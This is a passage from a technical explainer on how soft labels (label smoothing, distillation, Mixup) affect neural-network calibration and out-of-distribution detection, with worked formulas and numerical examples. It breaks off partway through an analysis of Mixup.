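# Soft labels in classifier training: effects on calibration and out-of-distribution detection

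## How soft labels are made, and how calibration and out-of-distribution detection are measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labeled examples. The usual label, called a hard or one-hot label, gives probability 1 to one class, such as cat, and 0 to all others. A soft label spreads the probability over more than one class, for instance 0.9 for cat and the remaining 0.1 shared among the other classes. Practitioners adopted soft labels mainly because they tend to raise accuracy, but soft labels also change the probabilities that the trained network outputs. People use those probabilities to decide how far to trust a prediction, which requires calibration, meaning that the network's confidence matches how often it is correct. They also use the network's outputs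 for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the training data.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each of the $K$ classes the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$, from the activations of the layer before (its features). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A network that classifies images as cat, dog, fox or truck might compute the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. Softmax converts these to the probabilities 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The largest, 0.83, is the network's confidence in its prediction.

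Training adjusts the network so as to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy between the label $q$ and the probabilities $p$:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, the loss has only one nonzero term, $-\log p_{\text{cat}}$, which is 0.185 here. Doubling every logit keeps the classes in the same order, with cat still first, but raises the probability of cat to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.021. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, give the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_k$ as $p_k - q_k$. For the correct class under a hard label, this is $p_k - 1$, which is negative at any finite logits. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct logit up relative to the rest, and the loss has no minimum at finite logits.

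Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. This does no harm on the training examples, where nearly all the predictions are right, but on new inputs some predictions are wrong and the extra confidence is unjustified. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which the cross-entropy on the same images rose, because the predicted probabilities were getting worse.

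### Ways of softening a label

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, write soft labels in a general form:

$$\tilde q = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\,q'$$

The soft label is $\tilde q = (1-\alpha)q + \alpha q'$, where $q$ is the hard label, $q'$ is another distribution over the classes, and $\alpha$ is the share given to $q'$. The class with the largest probability must be the same in $\tilde q$ as in $q$. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on $\tilde q$ minimizes the weighted sum $(1-\alpha)H(q,p) + \alpha H(q',p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted distribution.

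Label smoothing is the case in which $q'$ is the uniform distribution, with probability $1/K$ for every class, and $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength. Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to keep the largest logit from becoming much larger than the others. They used a strength of 0.1 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (they write $\epsilon$ for $\alpha$). One can also picture label smoothing as replacing the true class, with probability $\alpha$, by a class drawn uniformly at random from all $K$ classes. The draw can land on the true class, so the true class keeps probability $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$. No class has probability 0 in the smoothed label, so the loss now has its minimum at finite logits.

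Distillation takes $q'$ from the output of another network, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large network, or an average of many, into a small student network. They argue that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes carry information that a hard label lacks. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

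The teacher's small probabilities hardly affect the cross-entropy, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax. They train the student to match the result at the same temperature. They also add a second loss term, usually with a lower weight, for the hard label at temperature 1, and multiply the first term by $T^2$ because its gradients shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

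The general formula covers distillation only at $T=1$. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that the two loss terms then combine into one cross-entropy with a mixed label. At any other temperature, the student's probabilities differ between the two terms, so no single label reproduces the loss. The same paper notes that label smoothing is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that outputs the uniform distribution for every input. In self-distillation, the teacher and student share an architecture or are the same network at different stages of training. Here $\alpha$ denotes only smoothing strength, except in distillation, where it would be the teacher's share.

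Mixup does something different, because it alters the input as well. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it as training on blends of two randomly drawn examples:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The $x$'s are inputs (for photographs, grids of pixel values), the $y$'s are their hard labels, and the mixing weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta($\beta,\beta$) distribution. When the Mixup parameter $\beta$ is close to 0, almost every draw of $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1, so training is nearly the same as ordinary training. At $\beta=1$, all mixing weights are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues used $\beta=1$ on the small CIFAR photographs, but on ImageNet they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped and large values hurt. They write $\alpha$ for $\beta$, as do many later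 authors, and some authors write $\alpha$ for $\lambda$.

Label smoothing pairs an ordinary photograph of a cat with a label that is slightly less than certain. Mixup instead trains the network on blended images, so if every pixel is a mix of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph, the label gives the same proportions. The test images are all unblended, so what the network learned about confidence on blends has to carry over to them, and the two equations don't guarantee that it will.

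Soft labels can also come from people. If several annotators label the same photograph, their votes form a distribution that records real ambiguity, but this means paying for several judgements per photograph. The table shows each kind of label for the cat photograph, using the teacher logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 from above.

| Label | Cat | Dog | Fox | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
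| Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Teacher's output, $T=1$ | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's output, $T=2$ | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Mixup with a truck photograph, $\lambda=0.7$ (input blended too) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ten annotators, eight voting cat and two fox | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Label smoothing gives every cat in the training set the same label, so it adds no information about any particular picture. Labels from the teacher or the annotators vary from cat to cat. A mixup label depends only on which two classes are mixed and in what proportion, so a fox-like cat gets the same label as any other cat mixed with the same class in the same proportion.

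### Calibration, ECE and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. A finite test set never has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this. The standard workaround is to sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, and to compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

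$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes ten predictions, and the bins are 0.2 wide. Three of the five bins are empty. The other two look like this:

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.92 | 4 of 5 | 0.12 overconfident |
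| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 0.10 underconfident |

Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.11, or 11%. If the same ten predictions all go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.81, the accuracy is 0.80, and the ECE is 1%. With thousands of test images and the 15 bins that Guo and colleagues use, the choice of bins should have a much smaller effect, but it still has some. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) treats binning as a known source of bias and describes an adaptive variant in which every bin holds the same number of predictions.

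ECE has two further weaknesses that matter for soft labels. First, it uses the absolute value of the gap and so ignores its direction. A method that lowers confidence can therefore make an overconfident network equally underconfident without changing its ECE. Second, a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences are informative. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the degenerate case of a classifier that is perfectly calibrated because it assigns every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. In the example above, replacing all ten confidences with 0.8 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the user would have no way to tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one.

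Overconfidence can also be corrected after training. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before softmax, as distillation does with a teacher's logits, but $T$ is chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. A value above 1 lowers confidence (at $T=2$, confidence for the cat photograph drops from 0.83 to 0.58), and a value below 1 raises it. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%.

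Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also note that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 1. This is mostly a risk with small held-out sets.

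Temperature scaling repairs calibration with little computation, which complicates any test of soft labels. A soft-label network may have a much lower ECE than a hard-label network straight after training, but no advantage after temperature scaling is applied to both.

### Scores for out-of-distribution detection

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training classes and the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from elsewhere, usually from classes the network never trained on. Softmax has no "none of these" option, so a network trained only on cats, dogs, foxes and trucks will assign those four classes probabilities that sum to 1 even when the input is a picture of a bridge. A detector therefore computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Here, a high score means that the input resembles the training data, though some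 papers reverse the scale.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a score. It is the same number as the confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the name of the field and calls their score a baseline that is still not trivial to beat. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, without softmax. The k-nearest-neighbour score uses the features, one layer before the logits. It is the negative of the distance from the input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training example, so a shorter distance gives a higher score.

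There is also the energy score, which draws on all the logits together:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

usually with $T=1$. Large logits make the energy low, so low energy is the sign of a familiar input and detectors use $-E$ as the score. (Valdenegro-Toro gives the formula but describes OOD inputs as the ones with lower energy. By the formula itself that looks like a slip of sign.)

Scores computed from logits can use information that softmax discards. For the cat photograph, the maximum softmax probability is 0.83, the maximum logit is 4 and the negative energy is 4.19. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probability at 0.83, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but raises the other two scores to 9 and 9.19. A training method that changes the overall size of the logits, as label smoothing does, can therefore affect the three scores quite differently.

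### AUROC, FPR95 and the difference between order and value

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well the score separates in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two OOD inputs score 0.75 and 0.6. Of the six pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, only one is in the wrong order (0.7 against 0.75), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%.

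FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold instead of across all of them. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only three in-distribution inputs, the detector has to accept all three to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.7. It then accepts the OOD input at 0.75 and rejects the one at 0.6, so the FPR95 is 50%.

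Not all studies calculate this figure the same way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its figure is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the same five scores, that share is one in three. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Halving all five scores gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 against 0.375 and 0.30. Every pair keeps its order, so AUROC and FPR95 do not change. If the scores are confidences, however, calibration does change. Predictions that were right 90% of the time at a stated confidence of 0.9 are still right 90% of the time, but their stated confidence is now 0.45. Calibration depends on the absolute values of the confidences, while detection depends only on their order, so a classifier can do well at one and badly at the other.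 For example, the classifier with a constant confidence of 0.8 had an ECE of zero, but as an OOD detector it has an AUROC of 50% because all its scores are tied.

A network can also be far too confident on out-of-distribution inputs and still give them lower confidence than most in-distribution inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because the network was usually even more confident on real digits.

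Temperature scaling preserves the order of classes within each input, but it can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability, and so affect out-of-distribution detection with that score. For example, suppose one input has logits 12, 10, 0, 0 and another has 4, 0, 0, 0. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.88 and 0.95, but at $T=2$ they are 0.73 and 0.71, so the first input now ranks higher. Temperature scaling doesn't affect detection with the maximum logit score, because dividing all logits by the same $T$ preserves the order of inputs, or with the k-nearest-neighbour score, which doesn't use the temperature.

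Selective classification also depends on the order of the scores. The model withholds its least certain predictions, which reduces errors among the rest to the extent that wrong predictions score lower than correct ones. The inputs can all be in-distribution, so a score that works well for selective classification may still be bad at detecting unfamiliar classes.

### What counts as out of distribution

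An AUROC means little unless we know which OOD inputs it was measured on. OOD inputs are called near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck), Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near, and house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. They had to remove more than a thousand images from each of two collections because the images showed CIFAR classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that similarity of content doesn't clearly separate near from far, so they sort the test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them, which makes the labels depend partly on past results.

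The source of the inputs can also change while the classes stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given blurred photographs or drawings of dogs. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the right response is still "dog". Valdenegro-Toro uses "out-of-distribution" more broadly, to include dogs that look very unlike those in the training set. When only the source changes, each input still has a correct answer among the known classes, so one can measure whether confidence falls in step with accuracy. When the class is new, every prediction is wrong, so it is more useful to measure whether the input scores lower than inputs from known classes.

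The most direct way to teach a network this is to show it OOD inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss, which Lee and Cheon write essentially as

$$H(q,\,p_{\text{in}}) + w\,H(u,\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the network's probabilities for an in-distribution and an OOD input, $u$ is the uniform distribution and $w$ is a weight. The network learns to spread its probability evenly when it meets something strange. The drawbacks, as they describe them, are that accuracy on the original classes often drops a little and that no sample can represent everything a network might encounter.

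The loss for label smoothing is $(1-\alpha)H(q,p_{\text{in}}) + \alpha H(u,p_{\text{in}})$. Its second term has the same form as the second term of the outlier exposure loss, but is applied to in-distribution inputs. Lee and Cheon therefore suggest that smoothing works like outlier exposure applied to the wrong data, making in-distribution inputs harder to distinguish from out-of-distribution ones. The analogy is suggestive but not conclusive, since the first term still keeps the probability of the correct class well above the others.

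### The textbook claim

The standard view is that soft labels improve calibration. In draft lecture notes for a university course, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) says that a network trained only on zeros and ones learns to output zeros and ones, and that training on intermediate values makes it less overconfident. Valdenegro-Toro therefore recommends label smoothing, labels from several annotators and Mixup. Wang also lists label smoothing and Mixup as calibration methods. In an influential early paper, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that smoothing could reduce ECE about as well as temperature scaling in some of their tests.

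This is the claim to be tested, but it is imprecise. It depends on the hard-label network being overconfident, since lowering confidence otherwise makes calibration worse. It leaves open whether the comparison comes before or after temperature scaling. It also covers labels with quite different content, from a constant 0.025 for every wrong class to the votes of ten people on one photograph. Even where it holds, it implies nothing about OOD detection, because a network can become less confident about everything without getting better at ranking an in-distribution image, such as a cat, above an OOD one, such as a bridge.

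## Mathematical analysis of label smoothing

Cross-entropy has a minimum at finite logits when the label is smoothed, but not when it is hard. This minimum is easy to calculate and explains why label smoothing lowers confidence. Selective classification and OOD detection also depend on how the network ranks its inputs. Whether smoothing damages this ranking is harder to determine, and the arguments about it are less secure.

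### The best prediction and the logit gap

Since the derivative of the loss is the predicted probability minus the label, the loss reaches its minimum when the prediction equals the smoothed label: $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ for the correct class and $\alpha/K$ for every other. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. The correct logit must therefore exceed each wrong logit $z_j$ by

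$$z_{\text{true}} - z_j = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ this gap is 3.61 for 4 classes, 4.51 for 10 and 9.11 for 1,000. It grows because more classes share the same 0.1, so each wrong class gets a smaller probability. The confidence changes much less, from 0.925 for 4 classes to 0.91 for 10 and 0.9001 for 1,000.

To see what happens beyond the gap, take four classes and suppose that the correct logit exceeds three equal wrong logits by $g$. The smoothed loss is then

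$$\ln(1+3e^{-g}) + 0.075\,g$$

The logarithm is the ordinary hard-label loss, and the other term is a penalty proportional to the gap. The total loss is 0.49 at $g=2$, 0.35 at $g=3.61$ and 0.60 at $g=8$, whereas the hard-label loss at $g=8$ is only 0.001. *MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the penalty as $\alpha(z_{\text{true}}-\bar z)$, which label smoothing adds to the hard-label loss, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit.

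An input can be ambiguous, so let $\pi_k$ be the true probability that it belongs to class $k$, say 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for fox. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that the best prediction under label smoothing is $(1-\alpha)\pi_k+\alpha/K$. With $K=1{,}000$ classes and $\alpha=0.1$, a true probability of 0.7 becomes a confidence of 0.6301, and 0.95 becomes 0.8551. A network that fitted the smoothed labels perfectly would be underconfident on both inputs but would still rank them correctly. Subtracting $\alpha/K$ and dividing by $1-\alpha$ would recover the true probabilities. Label smoothing can therefore improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from another source, and any harm to the ranking must come from imperfect fit.

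The minimum fixes the differences between logits but not their average, and the maximum logit score depends on both. In practice the average tends to be close to zero. Xia and colleagues measured about 0.003 in an ImageNet network trained with $\alpha=0.2$. If the average is exactly zero, the correct logit equals $(1-1/K)$ times the gap, or 4.06 for ten classes at $\alpha=0.1$.

Hard-label networks don't have infinite logits either, because most training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, work out how the two interact in a simplified model. They treat the features of each training image as free variables, ignoring the layers that compute them, and penalise the squared size of both the features and the last layer's weights. They also assume equally many examples per class and at least as many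 feature dimensions as classes. Their solution amounts to the gap formula above with $\alpha$ replaced by

$$\alpha' = \alpha + \sqrt{KN}\,\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the penalties on weights and features. Weight decay therefore acts like extra smoothing. If the penalties contribute 0.01, for example, a ten-class network has a gap of 6.90 with hard labels and 4.41 with $\alpha=0.1$. Real recipes penalise the weights of the earlier layers rather than the features themselves, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect more than to its size.

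### Clusters at equal distances

The gap is the same for every wrong class, which has a consequence for the features. Write $x$ for an image's features and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$, so that the logit is the product $x\cdot w_k$ (leaving aside a constant per class). Müller and colleagues treat $w_k$ as a template for its class and expand the squared distance to it:

$$\|x-w_k\|^2 = x\cdot x - 2\,x\cdot w_k + w_k\cdot w_k$$

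The squared distance from an image's features $x$ to the template $w_k$ for class $k$ is $x\cdot x - 2x\cdot w_k + w_k\cdot w_k$, where $x\cdot w_k$ is the logit. The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually is too, so a higher logit means a shorter distance. The squared distance to a wrong template then exceeds the squared distance to the correct one by twice the difference in logits. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, this gap should be 9.02 for each wrong template. Since this holds for every cat image in the training set, the features of cat images cluster together, equally far from all the other templates.

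To examine this in trained networks, they took three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through their templates. On CIFAR-10, hard labels gave broad clusters, while labels smoothed with $\alpha=0.1$ gave tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Accuracy was practically the same, at 86.8% with hard labels and 86.7% with smoothed labels. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

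Their clearest example uses toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. With hard labels, the two poodle clusters lie close together, and individual poodles vary in their distance from the tench. With smoothed labels, the poodles lie along an arc at a nearly constant distance from the tench. The network still has trouble telling the two breeds apart, but its features no longer record how much a particular poodle looks like a tench.

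Resemblances between classes disappear because, for any given probability of the correct class, the smoothed loss is lowest when all wrong classes are equally probable. Guo, Ross and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the smoothed loss is 0.410, and it would drop to 0.387 if dog, fox and truck shared the remaining probability equally. The hard-label loss would not change, because it depends only on the probability of cat. Training with smoothed labels therefore penalises the network for treating a cat as more like a dog than like a truck.

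Müller and colleagues also tried to measure the lost information. They took 600 training images of airplanes and dogs and estimated how much information the difference between the two logits contains about which image was the input. This quantity can range from 0 to $\ln 600$, or about 6.4. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothed labels, where it ended slightly above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A value of exactly $\ln 2$ would mean that the logits identify only the image's class. The method assumes a bell-shaped distribution and covers only one pair of classes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact value.

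Zhou and colleagues provide larger-scale evidence from ResNet-50 image networks trained on ImageNet with hard or smoothed labels. Smoothing reduced their index of spread within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was 81.4% with the hard-label network's features and 74.6% with the smoothed network's, as one would expect if smoothing had discarded details that the ImageNet labels didn't require.

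Hard-label networks also develop tight, symmetrical clusters when training continues long after the training error has reached zero, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. Guo, Ross and colleagues trained networks for 800 passes through each of three small image datasets, with hard labels and with label smoothing at $\alpha=0.05$. The smoothed networks collapsed faster and further, and their clusters were more evenly arranged than equally tight clusters in the hard-label networks. The researchers also prove that, in the simplified model, smoothing makes the loss better conditioned around its minimum (its curvature varies less between directions), which would help to explain the faster collapse.

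Guo, Ross and colleagues describe two opposing effects of smoothing on calibration. Smoothing shrinks the features and the last layer's weights, which generally lowers confidence. But it also tightens the clusters, so a misclassified test image tends to land near the centre of the wrong class, where confidence is high. Temperature scaling can imitate the smaller logits but can't move an image out of the wrong cluster. Smoothing could therefore improve calibration straight after training, yet leave the network worse calibrated than one trained without smoothing once both temperatures are fitted. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence linking clustering to confident mistakes comes largely from a CIFAR-10 run in which clusters tightened while the loss on misclassified images rose, and many other things change during training.

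This geometric account also has limits. $K$ points can all be equally far apart only in a space of at least $K-1$ dimensions. Image classifiers usually have enough dimensions, but Müller and colleagues point out that a translation network choosing among roughly 30,000 word pieces with 512 feature dimensions does not. More importantly, the equations describe only training images. On CIFAR-100, a cluster that was very tight in training spread towards the centre on validation images, which allowed the network to still make less confident predictions. The derivation does not determine where an image of an unknown class would land. Tighter clusters could make such an image easier to detect with a k-nearest-neighbour score if it falls between them, but harder if it falls inside one.

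### Unequal pressure on the largest logit

The gradients give a more direct argument about ranking. Xia and colleagues wanted to explain why smoothed networks are worse at selective classification. They compare the two losses on an input with true class probabilities $\pi_k$. On average over the possible labels, the derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k-\pi_k$ for the hard-label loss and $p_k-(1-\alpha)\pi_k-\alpha/K$ for the smoothed loss. The difference, which they call the suppression gradient, is

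$$\alpha\left(\pi_k-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The network's own probability $p_k$ has cancelled out. Training moves a logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down relative to hard-label training. For the largest logit, $\pi_k$ is the chance that the prediction is correct, or $1-P_{\text{error}}$, which gives

$$\alpha\left(1-P_{\text{error}}-\frac{1}{K}\right)$$

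With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, smoothing's downward push on the largest logit is 0.0899 for a prediction with a 10% chance of being wrong and 0.0399 for one with a 60% chance. If the network gives both predictions a confidence of 0.8, the safer one tends to end up with the lower confidence, because smoothing pushes its largest logit down more than twice as hard. A user who withholds the least confident predictions would then withhold the safer one first. The push is proportional to $\alpha$, so stronger smoothing should make this ordering worse.

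An actual training example has a single label, so the prediction is either right or wrong. The suppression on the largest logit is $\alpha(1-1/K)=0.0999$ when the prediction is right and $-\alpha/K=-0.0001$ when it is wrong. The average suppression over nine right predictions and one wrong one is again 0.0899.

Zhou and colleagues arrive at a related conclusion by splitting the charge $\alpha(z_{\text{true}}-\bar z)$ into two sums:

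$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_m<z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}}-z_m)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{z_n>z_{\text{true}}}(z_{\text{true}}-z_n)$$

The sum over smaller logits restrains confidence. The sum over larger logits is zero when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and it falls as the wrong logits rise further above the correct one. Suppose the photograph with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 shows a fox, the class with logit 1. At $\alpha=0.1$ the sums are 0.025 and −0.1, so smoothing lowers the loss by 0.075, and would lower it further if the network predicted cat with more confidence. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification.

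The name overstates what happens in training, because the hard-label loss is still there. Its derivative with respect to the cat logit is 0.831, and smoothing reduces this to 0.806, so training still pushes the wrong logit down, only slightly less. In an ImageNet test by Zhou and colleagues, removing the error term from label smoothing raised accuracy only from 75.91% to 75.98%, which is less than the variation they report between runs. Adding the error term alone to the hard-label loss cut accuracy from 74.21% to 73.63%, but in that test they divided the sum by the number of logits above the correct one instead of by $K$, which gives the term far more weight than it has in label smoothing.

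Unequal suppression also doesn't necessarily change the ranking. In the earlier example of perfect fit, confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.8551 and from 0.7 to 0.6301. The reductions are 0.0949 and 0.0699, each equal to $\alpha(\pi_k-1/K)$, so the prediction more likely to be correct lost more confidence but still ranked higher. The argument of Xia and colleagues requires a network that gives similar confidence to predictions with very different chances of error. They acknowledge this and suggest that smoothing did less harm in their tests on small tabular datasets because the networks fitted those data better. Large image classifiers surely misjudge some inputs in this way, but we can't tell from the formula how many.

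Memorised training examples pose a further difficulty. If the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, as networks do on CIFAR-10, then nearly all receive the same suppression of $\alpha(1-1/K)$, however ambiguous they are. The unequal pressure would then have to come from earlier in training, when the network still made mistakes, and carry over to new images. The gradients are also calculated as if each logit could move independently, but real updates change weights that all inputs share.

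Measurements on new images fit the theory. Xia and colleagues compared ImageNet predictions that had the same maximum softmax probability. In the network trained with label smoothing, incorrect predictions had larger maximum logits than correct ones, while in the hard-label network the two groups had roughly similar maximum logits.

### From smaller logits to worse detection

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, by Xiong, Xu and Yao, extends the argument from mistakes to unfamiliar inputs. Its Proposition 4.1 states that in one step of training, the largest logit rises less (or falls more) under label smoothing or Mixup than under the hard-label loss. For label smoothing, this requires the suppression gradient just described to be non-negative. The gradient is positive for correctly classified examples but equals $-\alpha/K$ for misclassified ones, so the inequality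 fails there. This exception is minor because the failure is tiny and most training examples are classified correctly by the end of training.

Smaller logits do not in themselves hurt detection. If every input's largest logit fell by the same amount, or by the same percentage, the AUROC of the maximum logit score would not change. Proposition 4.2 deals with unequal percentages. Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the largest logits of an in-distribution and an OOD input, and let smoothing shrink them by the fractions $r_i$ and $r_o$. If $s_i$ is not negative and $1>r_i>r_o$, then

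$$P(s_i\ge s_o)\;\ge\;P\bigl((1-r_i)s_i\ge(1-r_o)s_o\bigr)$$

These probabilities are the AUROC before and after smoothing, so the AUROC cannot rise, and it falls whenever some pairs switch order. Dividing the comparison on the right by $1-r_o$ shows why. The in-distribution logit, multiplied by $(1-r_i)/(1-r_o) < 1$, must then exceed the original OOD logit.

In an invented example, the largest logit is 9 for an in-distribution input and 7 for an OOD input. If the 9 falls by 40% to 5.4 and the 7 falls by 20% to 5.6, the OOD input now ranks higher. Because 0.6/0.8 is 0.75, an in-distribution input needs an original logit above 7/0.75, or about 9.33, to stay ahead of this OOD input. If both logits had fallen by 40%, to 5.4 and 4.2, the in-distribution input would still rank higher. Xiong and colleagues show that the loss of AUROC grows with $(r_i-r_o)/(1-r_o)$, where $r_i$ and $r_o$ are the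 fractions by which the in-distribution and OOD logits fall. In this example, the expression equals 0.25.

The proposition is sound, but its conclusion depends on the condition $r_i>r_o$, which Xiong and colleagues measured rather than derived. In networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes, label smoothing and Mixup both shrank the largest logit proportionally more on in-distribution inputs than on OOD inputs. The training loss contains no OOD inputs, so no gradient acts directly on their logits, which depend on weights learned from other images. The reasoning about mistakes therefore extends to OOD inputs only by analogy. A prediction on an unknown class is always wrong, so $P_{\text{error}}=1$, and the formula would give no downward pressure.

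Average shrinkage isn't enough to apply the proposition either, because shrinkage varies across inputs. Suppose two in-distribution logits fall from 20 to 10 and from 6.5 to 5.85, while an OOD logit falls from 7 to 5.6. The in-distribution logits shrink by 30% on average and the OOD logit by 20%, yet the AUROC rises from 50% to 100%, because the second in-distribution logit starts below the OOD logit and ends above it. The measured averages make a drop in AUROC likely, but it can only be established by comparing the scores directly.

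## Mathematical analysis of Mixup

The best prediction for an ordinary photograph is harder to calculate under Mixup than under label smoothing, because the network trains on blended images. Theorists have had to simplify either the loss or the data to get exact results.

### Shrinkage plus noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrite Mixup as ordinary training on altered examples. Mixing example $i$ with example $j$ at weight $\lambda$ gives the same blend as mixing $j$ with $i$ at weight $1-\lambda$, so one can always put the example with the larger weight first. Call that weight $\theta$, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average $\bar\theta$. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the average input and label in the training set. The blends in which example $i$ has the larger weight then average out to

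$$\tilde x_i = \bar x + \bar\theta\,(x_i-\bar x) \qquad\qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y + \bar\theta\,(y_i-\bar y)$$

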